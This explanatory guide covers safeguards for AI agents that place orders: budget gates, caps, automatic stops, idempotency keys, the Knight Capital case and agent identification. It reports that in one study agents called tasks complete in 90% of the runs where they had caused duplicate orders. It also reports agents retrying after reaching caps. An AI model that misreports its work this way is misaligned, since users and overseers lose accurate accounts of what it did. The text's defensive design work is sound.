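To limit the total, the agent needs a shared budget, which is one cap on spending or number of orders across all vendors and all parts of the agent. Suppose the manager allows $500 for an office party, and the agent has spent $420 when it starts ten sub-agents to buy the remaining supplies. All ten check the budget at the same moment and see $80 left, so each places a $70 order. The total reaches $420 + $700 = $1,120.

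Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order of the steps. If the sub-agents had taken turns, the second would have seen $10 left and stopped. Code that passes a test with one sub-agent can therefore fail with ten.

The remedy is to reserve the money before ordering:

1. A sub-agent asks the gate to reserve $70.
2. The gate checks that $70 is available and deducts it, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. This leaves $10.
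3. The gate refuses the other nine requests.
4. The first sub-agent places its order. If the final price is $68, the gate returns $2 to the budget.
5. If the shop clearly refuses the order, the gate returns the full $70. If no reply arrives, it keeps the money reserved until someone finds out what happened.

Total spending stops at $490 or less. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents under resource limits, also distinguishes a check in advance, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation. When the outcome of an action is unclear and there is no better measurement, the system charges the maximum. The paper also warns that a bookkeeping failure after an action can't undo the action. The gate should therefore save each reservation to disk before the order goes out, because a crash could otherwise erase the record of a lunch that a restaurant is already cooking.

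Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this race with agents that spend money on calls to a language model. When the agents shared a counter without a lock (the mechanism that makes step 2 uninterruptible), they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three other designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock, stayed within budget in all 30 runs each. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets; the largest overrun cost one user about $2,150. These reports concern the cost of running agents, not purchases, and Khan selected them partly because they mentioned cost problems, so they can't show how often overruns happen.

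It might seem simpler to tell every sub-agent how much is left. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this with teams of three agents that shared a limit of 20 commands on one task. Each version of the test had five runs:

| What the team had | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| The limit alone | 5 of 5 |
| A live count of commands used | 4 of 5 |
| A program that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
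| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

Without enforcement, the teams used 57 to 72 commands. The live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, which was still above the limit of 20. When the program enforced the limit, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the average task score was no lower. The study used one model, and commands were free, so agents might be more careful with money. But a developer would be unwise to rely on that when enforcing a limit takes so little effort.

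Once someone has divided the budget into separate quotas, sub-agents don't need a shared counter, so this method suits sub-agents running on different computers. The drawback is that an order can be too large for any one quota even when the remaining budget would cover it. If the agent divides the last $80 equally among ten sub-agents, each has $8 and none can place a $70 order.

Software that divides a budget among agents also has to divide it correctly. In the software that *Concordat* (2026) describes, an agent that hands work to a sub-agent also hands over part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same money. But an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $80 could have given a sub-agent minus $100 and ended up with $180. The developers fixed this in the next version.

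### What else to count

A spending cap doesn't limit orders that cost nothing, such as tables booked without a deposit. It also fails to limit cancelled orders if the gate returns refunded money to the budget, because the agent can order from ten restaurants in turn and cancel each order after the kitchen has started cooking. Zhu and Wang describe both gaps for agents that acquire online resources. An agent allowed one helper might sign up four free ones, and a refund may return the money without removing the access the agent bought. When an ordering agent gets a refund, the money should return to its budget, but the cancelled order should still count toward the limit on the number of orders.

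The gate therefore needs several counts. For one Friday's team lunch, they might be:

| Cap | Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $750 | A list that has become much more expensive than the approved $720 |
| Orders | 12 | Three more Fridays |
| Different vendors | 12 | Small orders spread over dozens of businesses |
| Orders per vendor | 1 | A second lunch from the same restaurant |
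| Orders awaiting a reply | 3 | Twelve orders going out before the first problem comes back |

The cap on different vendors mainly protects the businesses. The manager loses the same $720 whether the agent places twelve orders of $60 or 72 orders of $10, but in the second case 72 businesses have to deal with her mistake. Enquiries need their own cap, as with Google's calls to groomers, because they take up staff time without counting towards any of these limits.

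The effect of the cap on simultaneous orders depends on when the gate counts an order as finished. If it waits for delivery, the agent can never have more than three lunches on the way, and the team can't eat together. If it waits only for the restaurant's acceptance, all twelve orders can be accepted before a courier discovers that the address is wrong. Only acceptance is practical for this lunch, so another check has to catch the wrong address.

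A guard can also fail by counting the wrong thing. In an earlier round of Heng's tests, a guard made no difference because it tracked an internal record rather than the commands the teams ran, and they ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. Khan found that limiting an agent's steps is a poor substitute for limiting its spending. In one test, an agent spent almost 14 times its intended budget. A gate that counts only calls to a platform's ordering tool would miss an order placed by telephone.

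To find such gaps, the developer should regularly compare the gate's record with bank statements and vendors' confirmations. An order that appears in either of those but not in the gate's record has bypassed the gate. The developer should also check any cap that has never blocked an order, because it may be set high or may not be connected to anything.

### Stopping automatically and ordering in stages

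When an agent hits a cap, it may try again. In Heng's runs with an enforced limit, the teams made between 1 and 32 further attempts after reaching it. Repeated attempts suggest that something has gone wrong, and the next one might get past the cap. An automatic stop therefore blocks all further orders until a person restarts the agent.

For the team lunch, the gate might stop everything after three refused orders in a row, or after a single order that doesn't match the approved list. It could warn the manager when spending reaches 80% of the budget. The stop has to apply to waiting orders, retries and every sub-agent, and the model must not be able to lift it. If the gate can't read its counts, it should block all orders.

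If the automatic stop is triggered by a false alarm at 11:55, half the team could go without lunch. The notification should list which orders have gone out and which haven't, so the manager can order the rest herself. The stop doesn't cancel orders that restaurants have already accepted.

Releasing orders in stages limits how many businesses receive a mistaken order. An agent ordering from twelve restaurants could order from one first, then check the dishes, price, time and address in the restaurant's confirmation against the approved list. If everything matches, it orders from three more, checks again, and releases the remaining eight. If all twelve orders had the wrong address, only the first restaurant would receive it. The program should do the comparison, because a model that misread the address once may misread it again.

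Staging orders by restaurant works best for mistakes that all the orders share. If only the steakhouse order is wrong, and the agent picks the first restaurant at random, the first check has an 11 in 12 chance of missing the mistake. Staging by restaurant also can't reveal that the agent has misread "on Friday" as every Friday, because the first Friday's orders are all correct. For a standing request, the agent should treat the first occasion as a separate stage and ask before repeating the order.

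### How 212 orders became millions at Knight Capital

The best-documented failure of this kind happened at Knight Capital, a broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues, a form of fan-out that didn't involve AI.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with old code. A function called Power Peg used to send out small orders until a counter of shares traded reached the size of the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

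In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's new code reused a setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg. Technicians installed the code over several days, a few servers at a time, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers and nobody checked. The staged release probably had little chance of revealing the mistake, because the programme that would use the setting didn't start until 1 August.

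That morning, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information.

| What happened | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that set it off | 212 |
| Orders sent to the market | Millions (the SEC gives no exact number) |
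| Completed trades | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Time | About 45 minutes |
| Knight's loss | Over $460 million |

That is almost 19,000 trades for each customer order, at nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order, so SMARS kept sending orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was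 heavy.

The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused Power Peg to start on those too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The developer of an ordering agent can avoid this error with a rule to block all orders before looking for the cause.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

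### What brokers have to check before an order goes out

The SEC had adopted that rule, officially Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar market, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order reaches the market:

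| A broker's controls must | A similar control for an ordering agent |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit | A budget for each user and one for the whole agent provider |
| Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, individually or over a short period | Caps on price and quantity, and a rate limit |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | A cap on repeat orders from one vendor |
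| Block orders that break rules applying before entry, or that the customer may not place | A list of forbidden goods and vendors |
| Restrict the system to approved people and accounts | Separate permission to order |

The broker must also send trading reports to its surveillance staff immediately, review its controls every year, and have its chief executive certify them.

None of the safeguards described so far includes a limit for the broker as a whole. If a faulty update makes an agent order one extra lunch for each of 10,000 users, restaurants receive 10,000 unwanted orders, even though every user may still be within budget. Only the agent provider can see this pattern, so it needs a cap across all its users, or at least an alarm when orders rise far above normal.

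The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that under the rule, brokers must count orders when they enter them, without waiting to see which lead to trades, because exposure can build up very quickly. They may count an order at less than its full value if, according to a sound model, it probably won't be filled. A food order that the user has paid for will usually go ahead, so an agent should count it in full.

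The SEC also allows a broker to divide a customer's total limit among markets. A customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five markets can have a limit of $200,000 at each. This is the quota method, and it has the same drawback, because the broker can't use what is left of one market's limit to raise another's.

Brokers have to keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. The SEC argued that a customer who controlled them would in effect be "policing itself". The same reasoning supports keeping an agent's limits where its model cannot change them.

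The comparison with consumer orders is useful mainly for designing the gate. In both cases, software can turn one instruction into many orders before a person can react, and a check just before submission can stop them. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. An agent can make the equivalent comparison by checking each order against the list the user approved.

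Knight's customers had stated exactly how many shares they wanted, so a working counter would have stopped the orders at that number. "Get the team lunch" doesn't specify a number, so until the manager approves a list, the gate has nothing precise to compare the orders with and can only apply general caps.

Consumer orders also lack an obvious place for a compulsory check. A stock exchange accepts orders only from its members and subscribers, and the SEC can hold those firms responsible. Restaurants take orders from anyone, by app, website or telephone. An agent with a phone line and a saved card can avoid a check that another company runs, so a rule like this would probably have to apply to agent providers, who are harder to define and supervise.

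The losses also differ. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, although at a terrible price, and had to bear the loss itself. Nobody can resell 36 cooked lunches at 2 pm, and the restaurants may end up paying for them. A consumer order is smaller and slower than a burst of share trading, so people have a better chance to intervene.

### How much a clean test proves

Before release, a developer might run 300 test instructions and find that the agent never exceeds its limits. This is encouraging, but it leaves room for many failures. If the true chance of a breach per instruction is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

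(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent commits no breaches in 300 trials, the upper bound on its breach rate is 1%. At 10,000 instructions a day, it could still commit up to 100 breaches a day, though the true number may well be zero.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Possible breaches a day at 10,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
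| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

By the same calculation, Khan's 30 clean runs with a lock are, on their own, compatible with a breach rate of about 10%. The approximation is too rough for Heng's five clean runs, but the exact formula gives 45%. The better reason to trust these designs is that a correctly written lock makes the race impossible, and anyone can check the code.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred versions of the same lunch request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. Even varied requests may never produce two simultaneous orders or a lost reply, so the developer has to create such conditions on purpose by sending ten reservations at once, cutting the connection after an order, restarting the program halfway through a batch, and placing orders just as a daily limit resets.

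It helps to test the gate separately from the model, by replacing the model with a simple script that tries to order as fast as possible from every vendor, with payments going to a test account. If the gate works, the script's orders will stop at the caps. Trials with the real model then show how often the gate blocks its orders. This affects how annoying the agent is to use, but no longer determines how much it can spend.

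The developer needs to repeat both kinds of test whenever the model or the code changes, because earlier clean results came from a different system. Knight's counter worked until the firm moved it in 2005, and nobody noticed the fault for seven years.

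## Preventing duplicate orders and cancelling surplus ones

When a reply goes missing, the order gate keeps the money reserved, but the agent still has to decide whether to order again. The office may get two lunches if it does, and somebody may go without if it doesn't.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

A program that sends an order waits for a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, and then gives up. This is a timeout, and it shows only that no reply came. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, built a test of AI agents around three things that may have happened to the original request. Applied to one lunch, they look like this:

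| What happened to the first order | Lunches if the agent orders again | Lunches if it doesn't | Lunches if it repeats the order with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and will never go through | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The restaurant's system is still processing it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It went through, but the agent can't see it yet | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A careful agent that gets no reply to an order checks the restaurant's list of orders before ordering again. This works if the order is already on the list and only the reply got lost. If the system is still processing the order, the agent doesn't find it and orders again, and then both orders go through.

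Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the list of orders before reordering can't by itself rule out a duplicate. Suppose the agent always replaces a lost order within a time T after the timeout, and a new order takes a time λ to appear on the list. If the first order goes through more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if that order had been lost. It therefore reorders, and both orders go through. With T = 5 minutes and λ = 1 minute, this happens to any order that goes through more than six minutes after the timeout. Waiting fully prevents duplicates only if the agent knows the longest time an order can take, and few services publish that figure.

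### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key lets the vendor recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. The payment company Stripe explains its version in Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. For a card payment through API v1, one of its two interfaces, the process is roughly this:

1. The program generates a long random key and saves it with the details of the payment.
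2. It sends the request and the key to Stripe.
3. Stripe starts to process the payment and saves its response under that key.
4. If no reply arrives, the program sends the same details with the same key. Stripe returns the saved response and doesn't charge the card again.
5. If the details have changed, Stripe returns an error.
6. After 24 hours, the program stops retrying. Stripe may have deleted the key by then and would treat the request as a new payment. The program has to look up the original payment instead.

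The saved response can be an error. If Stripe's server failed partway through a request, each retry with the same key returns the same error, even though the payment may have succeeded. Retrying with a new key could charge the card twice, so the program again has to check whether the payment went through. Stripe's newer API v2 keeps keys for 30 days and tries to complete a failed request when the program retries it.

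Other companies keep keys for different periods. The billing company Chargebee recognises a repeated key for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. A retry after an hour would be safe at Stripe but could create a duplicate at Chargebee. A developer also has to check which action the key covers, because a key that prevents a second payment may not stop the restaurant's system from creating a second order.

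The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, is working on a common format for idempotency keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), the latest draft, dated 22 October, says a server should return error 400 if a required key is missing, 409 if the first request is still running, and 422 if the key is reused with different contents. It also says a client can't assume a server will respect the key unless the client already knows that it does. A developer can check by sending the same order twice in the vendor's test system and counting how many orders it creates.

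### What the checkout protocols require

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shared set of rules for agents that buy from merchants. The current draft of UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives a purchase the status `complete_in_progress` once the merchant has accepted the request to complete it. While the purchase has this status, the agent's side must not start another completion, with a narrow exception for recovering a lost response. It can call Get Checkout to see what the merchant has recorded. A cancellation can arrive just as the order goes through, so the agent must not treat the purchase as cancelled until the merchant confirms the cancellation.

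Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, supports UCP and requires an idempotency key for both completing and cancelling a checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol listed the key as optional in its March 2026 documentation, but a merchant returns an error if an agent tries to complete a session that has already been completed or cancelled. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* told merchants in September 2025 to test before launch that repeating a call with the same key gives the same result. The payment company Adyen makes the calls for looking up and cancelling a session optional in its version of the protocol, so an agent may not be able to rely on either.

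These rules prevent duplicate orders only within a single checkout. If the agent opens a new checkout for the same lunch with a new key, the merchant has no reason to treat the second order as a repeat.

Restaurants may have less protection against duplicate orders than shops. In August 2026 UCP still listed its detailed food specifications as coming soon. Swiggy's ordering call requires only a delivery address, so an agent can place an order without a key. An ordinary website may not accept a key from the agent, and a person taking orders by phone doesn't. In those cases the agent has to check the order history or call back to find out whether the order went through.

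### How often agents duplicate actions

Li measured duplicates in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. The agents used six services, including billing, email and software deployment, while the test program deliberately caused faults. A ledger recorded what each service actually did. No run involved food or a real business, so the rates are most useful for comparing faults and remedies.

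Among the six strongest models, a lost reply led to duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, because the models usually checked before trying again. Duplicates occurred in 56% of runs when the original request was late, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. The agent saw no error in the last case, so only a key sent in advance could have prevented those duplicates.

Most of the services' tools didn't accept keys. Li then ran four of the models again with keys available for every action that could create a duplicate:

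| What went wrong | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The action went through late | 61% | 9% |
| The service completed half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, without being told to. Some duplicates remained because the agents didn't always use the keys correctly. After a late action, agents retried with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

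Liu and colleagues found another reason not to let the model choose the key. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one. When they described the irrelevant key as an "Alternative key string", Luna repeated the request with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials. When they called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The study covers four software tasks, and the researchers deliberately supplied the misleading key, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But the program around the model can easily avoid the problem by storing the key and adding it to the repeated request itself.

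Waiting helped when delays were short. In Li's runs with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the correct result 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the correct result only 84% of the time, and an average run took about 50 simulated minutes. If an agent waited that long before reordering lunch, the food could arrive too late.

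Letting an agent check whether an action went through can cause more duplicates if the check shows old information. When an action wasn't safe to repeat, the strongest models duplicated it in about 30% of runs if they could look it up, because they trusted a list that couldn't yet show it. The rate was only 13% when they had no way to look it up, since they usually asked a human operator instead.

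Li's tasks ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late actions. Few people ordering lunch would think to add such a request. They also couldn't count on the agent to tell them about a duplicate, because agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

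*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a program that checks the result before it retries. In 300 runs with one small Gemini model, the program cut duplicates at the highest fault level from 72% on one task and 76% on the other to 20% on both, which is still high. The comparison favors the program, because the researchers had told the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

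### Reworded requests and replacement restaurants

Some developers calculate the key from the request so that they don't have to store it. Mansoor and colleagues combine the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period, and turn them into a short code. This works if every retry has the same contents. But if an agent first writes "four biryanis, not spicy" and then "4 mild biryanis", the code changes and the restaurant receives what looks like a new order.

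The key also changes if another sub-agent retries, or if the retry falls in the next time period. If two colleagues separately want the same dish from the same restaurant, the agent may calculate the same key for both, and only one order goes through. Mansoor and colleagues didn't test these cases, but they follow from how the key works. A random key avoids these problems if the program saves it with the exact request and resends both unchanged, without letting the model rewrite the order.

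A key doesn't prevent duplicate orders when the agent switches restaurants. Suppose the order to restaurant A times out and the agent buys the same person's lunch from restaurant B. Each restaurant has received only one request with one key, so both prepare the meal and the person gets two lunches.

The remedy is a record of needs, kept outside the model. The program creates an entry for every person's lunch when the office manager approves the list:

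| Need | State | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch, Friday 4 December, person 7 | Unknown since 10:31 | Noodle bar |
| Lunch, Friday 4 December, person 8 | Confirmed | Biryani house |
| Lunch, Friday 4 December, person 9 | Open | None |

Before it contacts any restaurant, the program looks up the need. It may order for person 9, but not for persons 7 or 8. It looks up person 9's lunch and marks it as taken in one uninterruptible step, as it does when reserving money, so two sub-agents can't both order it. Person 7's lunch stays blocked at every restaurant until the noodle bar confirms that it has no order and won't accept a late one, or until the manager decides to risk a duplicate.

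The record doesn't prevent duplicates if the same need appears under two names. One sub-agent might add "drinks for Friday" and another "refreshments for the meeting", and both could then order. The program should accept only needs the user has approved, and ask the user about any new one. The record also misses orders that people place themselves, such as a sandwich the manager buys for person 7 in another app.

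Duplicates show up as two confirmations for one need, or as a confirmation that matches no need. If the program counts these regularly, it can measure the factor c from the earlier count of orders instead of guessing it.

### Spacing out the retries

When retrying is safe, the agent should still wait between attempts. A common method is to double the wait each time, for example 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds. Five retries then take about a minute, and a platform that is having problems gets more time to recover before each one.

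Random waits spread out the retries of agents that fail together, which doubling the wait alone doesn't do. If an ordering platform stalls and 1,000 agents time out at once, they will all retry two seconds later. If each instead picks a random wait of up to 32 seconds, the platform receives about 31 requests a second. The agent should also have a retry limit, after which it asks the user.

In *The Customer Agent Stampede*, Avaya, which sells customer-service software, repeats Google's warning that retries in several layers can multiply. If the model makes up to three attempts, the program makes three for each of those, and a software library makes three for each of the program's, the restaurant could receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. In Li's runs, automatic retries that the model couldn't see reduced the share of correct results from 72% to 50%. Developers should switch off such retries for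 ordering calls that have no idempotency key.

Status checks also need spacing. In a planning scenario from Avaya, 10,000 agents each check on a delivery six times an hour, which makes 60,000 enquiries an hour about 10,000 deliveries. Delays do not prevent duplicate orders, because a retry without a key may be a new order however long the agent waits before sending it.

### Seven confirmed, two refused and three unknown

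Suppose the agent sends the manager's twelve approved orders at 10:30. By 10:35 it has these results:

| Result | Restaurants | Meals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Biryani house, taco counter, salad bar, burger place, pizzeria, sandwich shop, Korean grill | 23 | $426 |
| Refused | Sushi shop, falafel stand | 5 | $111 |
| Unknown | Noodle bar, curry house, steakhouse | 8 | $183 |

An agent that simply tries to finish the job might reorder all 13 missing meals elsewhere, and up to eight of them could be duplicates. A safer sequence is:

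1. Stop. The program blocks all new orders and retries, including replacements for the sushi and falafel. It returns $111 to the budget but keeps the $183 for the unknown orders reserved.
2. Query. The noodle bar's system has the order. The curry house's system doesn't, but the order could still be on its way. This restaurant accepts keys, so the program sends the identical request again with the original key and receives a confirmation. The steakhouse's system doesn't respond.
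3. Reconcile. The program compares its record with the restaurants' confirmations and the payments. Nine restaurants have now confirmed 29 meals for $543. But the burger place has issued two order numbers, because a software library retried the request unseen.
4. Cancel. The program cancels the second burger order, by telephone if necessary, and checks that the first is still valid. If it simply asked the restaurant to "cancel the burger order", it might lose both.
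5. Tell the user and the vendors. The manager learns that 29 meals are coming, five people need another restaurant, and two steakhouse meals are uncertain. The burger place gets one message that states which order number to keep and which to drop. This is much easier to deal with than the run of "EMERGENCY" emails from the AI-run café in Stockholm.

As with the confirmation, the program should write this summary itself, given how often Li's agents reported success after causing a duplicate.

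Cancelling before reordering also matters for the budget. The nine confirmed orders ($543), the steakhouse reservation ($66) and the surplus burgers ($72) leave $69 of the $750 cap, which isn't enough to replace the sushi and falafel at $111. Once the burger place cancels and refunds the duplicate, $141 is available. The manager still has to approve the replacements, since she approved different restaurants, and she may have to raise the cap on the number of orders.

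She also has to decide what to do about the steakhouse order. Let p be the chance that the steakhouse has it. If she buys two other meals at about the same price, she wastes roughly $66 with probability p. If she does nothing, two people miss lunch with probability 1 − p. If avoiding that is worth $50 to her, she should replace the meals when 50(1 − p) > 66p, or when p is below about 43%. Nobody knows p exactly, but at 10:45 she still has time to phone the steakhouse. At 12:15 she may prefer to buy the sandwiches, and she should then tell the steakhouse not to cook the original order if it hasn't started.

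### Why a cooked meal has no compensating action

Cancelling the surplus burgers is a compensating action, which reverses the effect of a step that has succeeded. The idea is well known from "Sagas", a 1987 paper by the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, each paired with a compensating transaction that undoes it. If one fails, the system can run the compensating transactions for the earlier ones in reverse order.

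This suits a trip in which the hotel is useless without the flight, so the agent cancels the hotel if the flight falls through. The team lunch is different, because 23 people can still eat if the sushi shop refuses the order. There, the agent should cancel only the surplus orders and try to fill the remaining needs.

Compensation also depends on what the vendor has done in the meantime. A restaurant can release a booked table, but it can't recover the ingredients of a biryani it has already cooked. A refund reverses only the payment. Li likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

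An agent should leave the steps it can't undo until last. If a lunch depends on a meeting room, the agent should confirm the room before ordering the food. If it orders the food first and the booking fails, twelve restaurants might already be cooking.

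## How vendors identify, limit and refuse agents

Suppose an agent misreads a request and orders the same office lunch from forty restaurants. Each restaurant receives one order with a plausible address and a valid payment. It can limit what it accepts from one customer, but nothing in the order shows that the customer has also ordered from thirty-nine other restaurants.

### Who can see all forty orders

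Other companies may see more of them:

| Party | What it can see | What it could limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | The instruction and every order its software places | Orders per instruction, and orders across all its users | Orders the user places another way |
| Ordering platform | All orders from one account on that platform | Orders and different restaurants per account | The instruction, and orders made elsewhere |
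| Payment provider | Payments from one card or account | Total spending and number of payments | Free bookings, other cards, and usually the dishes |

The agent provider is in the best position because it can compare the orders with what the user asked for. The platform sees all forty orders only if they all go through it. If the platform collects the money for its restaurants, as Swiggy does, the card company may see forty payments to the platform without knowing how many restaurants are involved.

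If a user orders from five different restaurants within ten minutes, a platform could hold the fifth order and ask the user about it in its app. It should ask before refusing, because the office manager, who wants all twelve lunches, would trigger the same rule. Some booking software, such as Fernando Moya's in Madrid, already makes a similar check.

### How an agent signs its web requests

A vendor that wants separate rules for agents first has to recognise them. Browsers and other programs normally identify themselves in a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can copy another's. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because many agents run on rented servers and the address may identify only the servers' owner.

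Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for agents to identify themselves with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, and Major at Google. For an order on a restaurant's website, the steps are roughly these:

1. The agent provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
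2. When the agent contacts the restaurant's site, its software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site, and it includes the time it was made, an expiry time and a code for the key. The request should also give the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy. A company that filters the site's traffic can do this for it.
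4. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. If the request has no signature, the site can refuse it and ask for one.
5. The site applies its own policy. It can allow, slow down or block all requests linked to that address.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address. This lets a restaurant recognise an agent it has dealt with before and prevents anyone without the key from impersonating that agent. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. All forty mistaken lunch orders could therefore have valid signatures.

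The signature doesn't identify the user either. If a restaurant allows ten orders an hour from each agent provider's address, it might refuse the eleventh person who orders through a popular assistant, even though each person ordered only one meal. To limit orders per customer, the restaurant still needs an account, phone number or payment card.

A minimal signature also gives an order weak protection. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours, which is still long enough for someone to place an order with a copied signature. They also recommend signing the type of request and the page it goes to, and adding a random value that lets the site detect reuse. Signing the contents of the request is optional, but a developer should include it along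 with the other protections when the agent places an order, so that nobody can reuse the signature for a larger order.

Web Bot Auth is still an unfinished standard. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took over the proposal on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Signing is voluntary and meant for agent providers that want sites to recognise them. A provider that a site has blocked can publish a new key at a new address.

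### Visa's list of approved agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds vetting by Visa. An agent provider applies to the company, which checks the agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The merchant then checks the signature on a request against Visa's directory of approved agents. The protocol uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth, according to Finextra's *The Role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in Agentic Commerce*.

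The agent also sends information about the purchase. According to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, this includes a statement that the agent wants to look at or buy a specific product, data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant, and, optionally, payment information. The merchant can use the account data to apply its usual limit per customer, which it can't do with the agent's signature alone.

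Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* also claims that a merchant can verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. This would be useful, but a user who lets an agent act for them may not want a particular order. Geoffrey Fowler let Operator use his grocery accounts but didn't want the eggs it bought. To check the user's limits, a merchant needs something like a payment mandate.

Visa's approval gives merchants a possible remedy that Web Bot Auth lacks. If an agent repeatedly places unwanted orders, Visa could presumably remove it from the directory, and the agent couldn't return by changing its web address. But this would happen only after the first restaurants had cooked the food and someone had connected their complaints. The directory also doesn't help a restaurant that takes bookings by telephone.

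### Rules that agents can read

A website can publish its rules in a file that programs read. The best-known format, robots.txt, lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. It dates from the early web and is meant mainly for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. It has no standard way for a restaurant to state that an agent may read the menu and book one table, but not three.

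The "Permission Manifests" proposal would let a site state such rules in a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which lists the interactions the site allows and can direct agents to a software interface. A restaurant might let agents read the menu freely, require a person to approve each booking and allow one booking per customer per evening. An agent's software could check these rules before it acts, so the model wouldn't have to find and interpret a long page of terms.

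A manifest can't stop an agent whose developer ignores it. There is some reason to expect this, because *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found crawlers obey stricter robots.txt instructions less often. Agents that buy things may behave differently, since their providers often want to work with the shops. A manifest saves those providers from guessing what each site permits. The manifest states the rules, and a signature helps the site identify an agent that has broken them.

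In July 2025, Shopify added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files that forbids agents to complete a payment without a final review step. From February 2026, eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me" agents and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. eBay's rule is part of a contract with the account holder, whereas Shopify's notice relies on the agent's developer to read it and comply.

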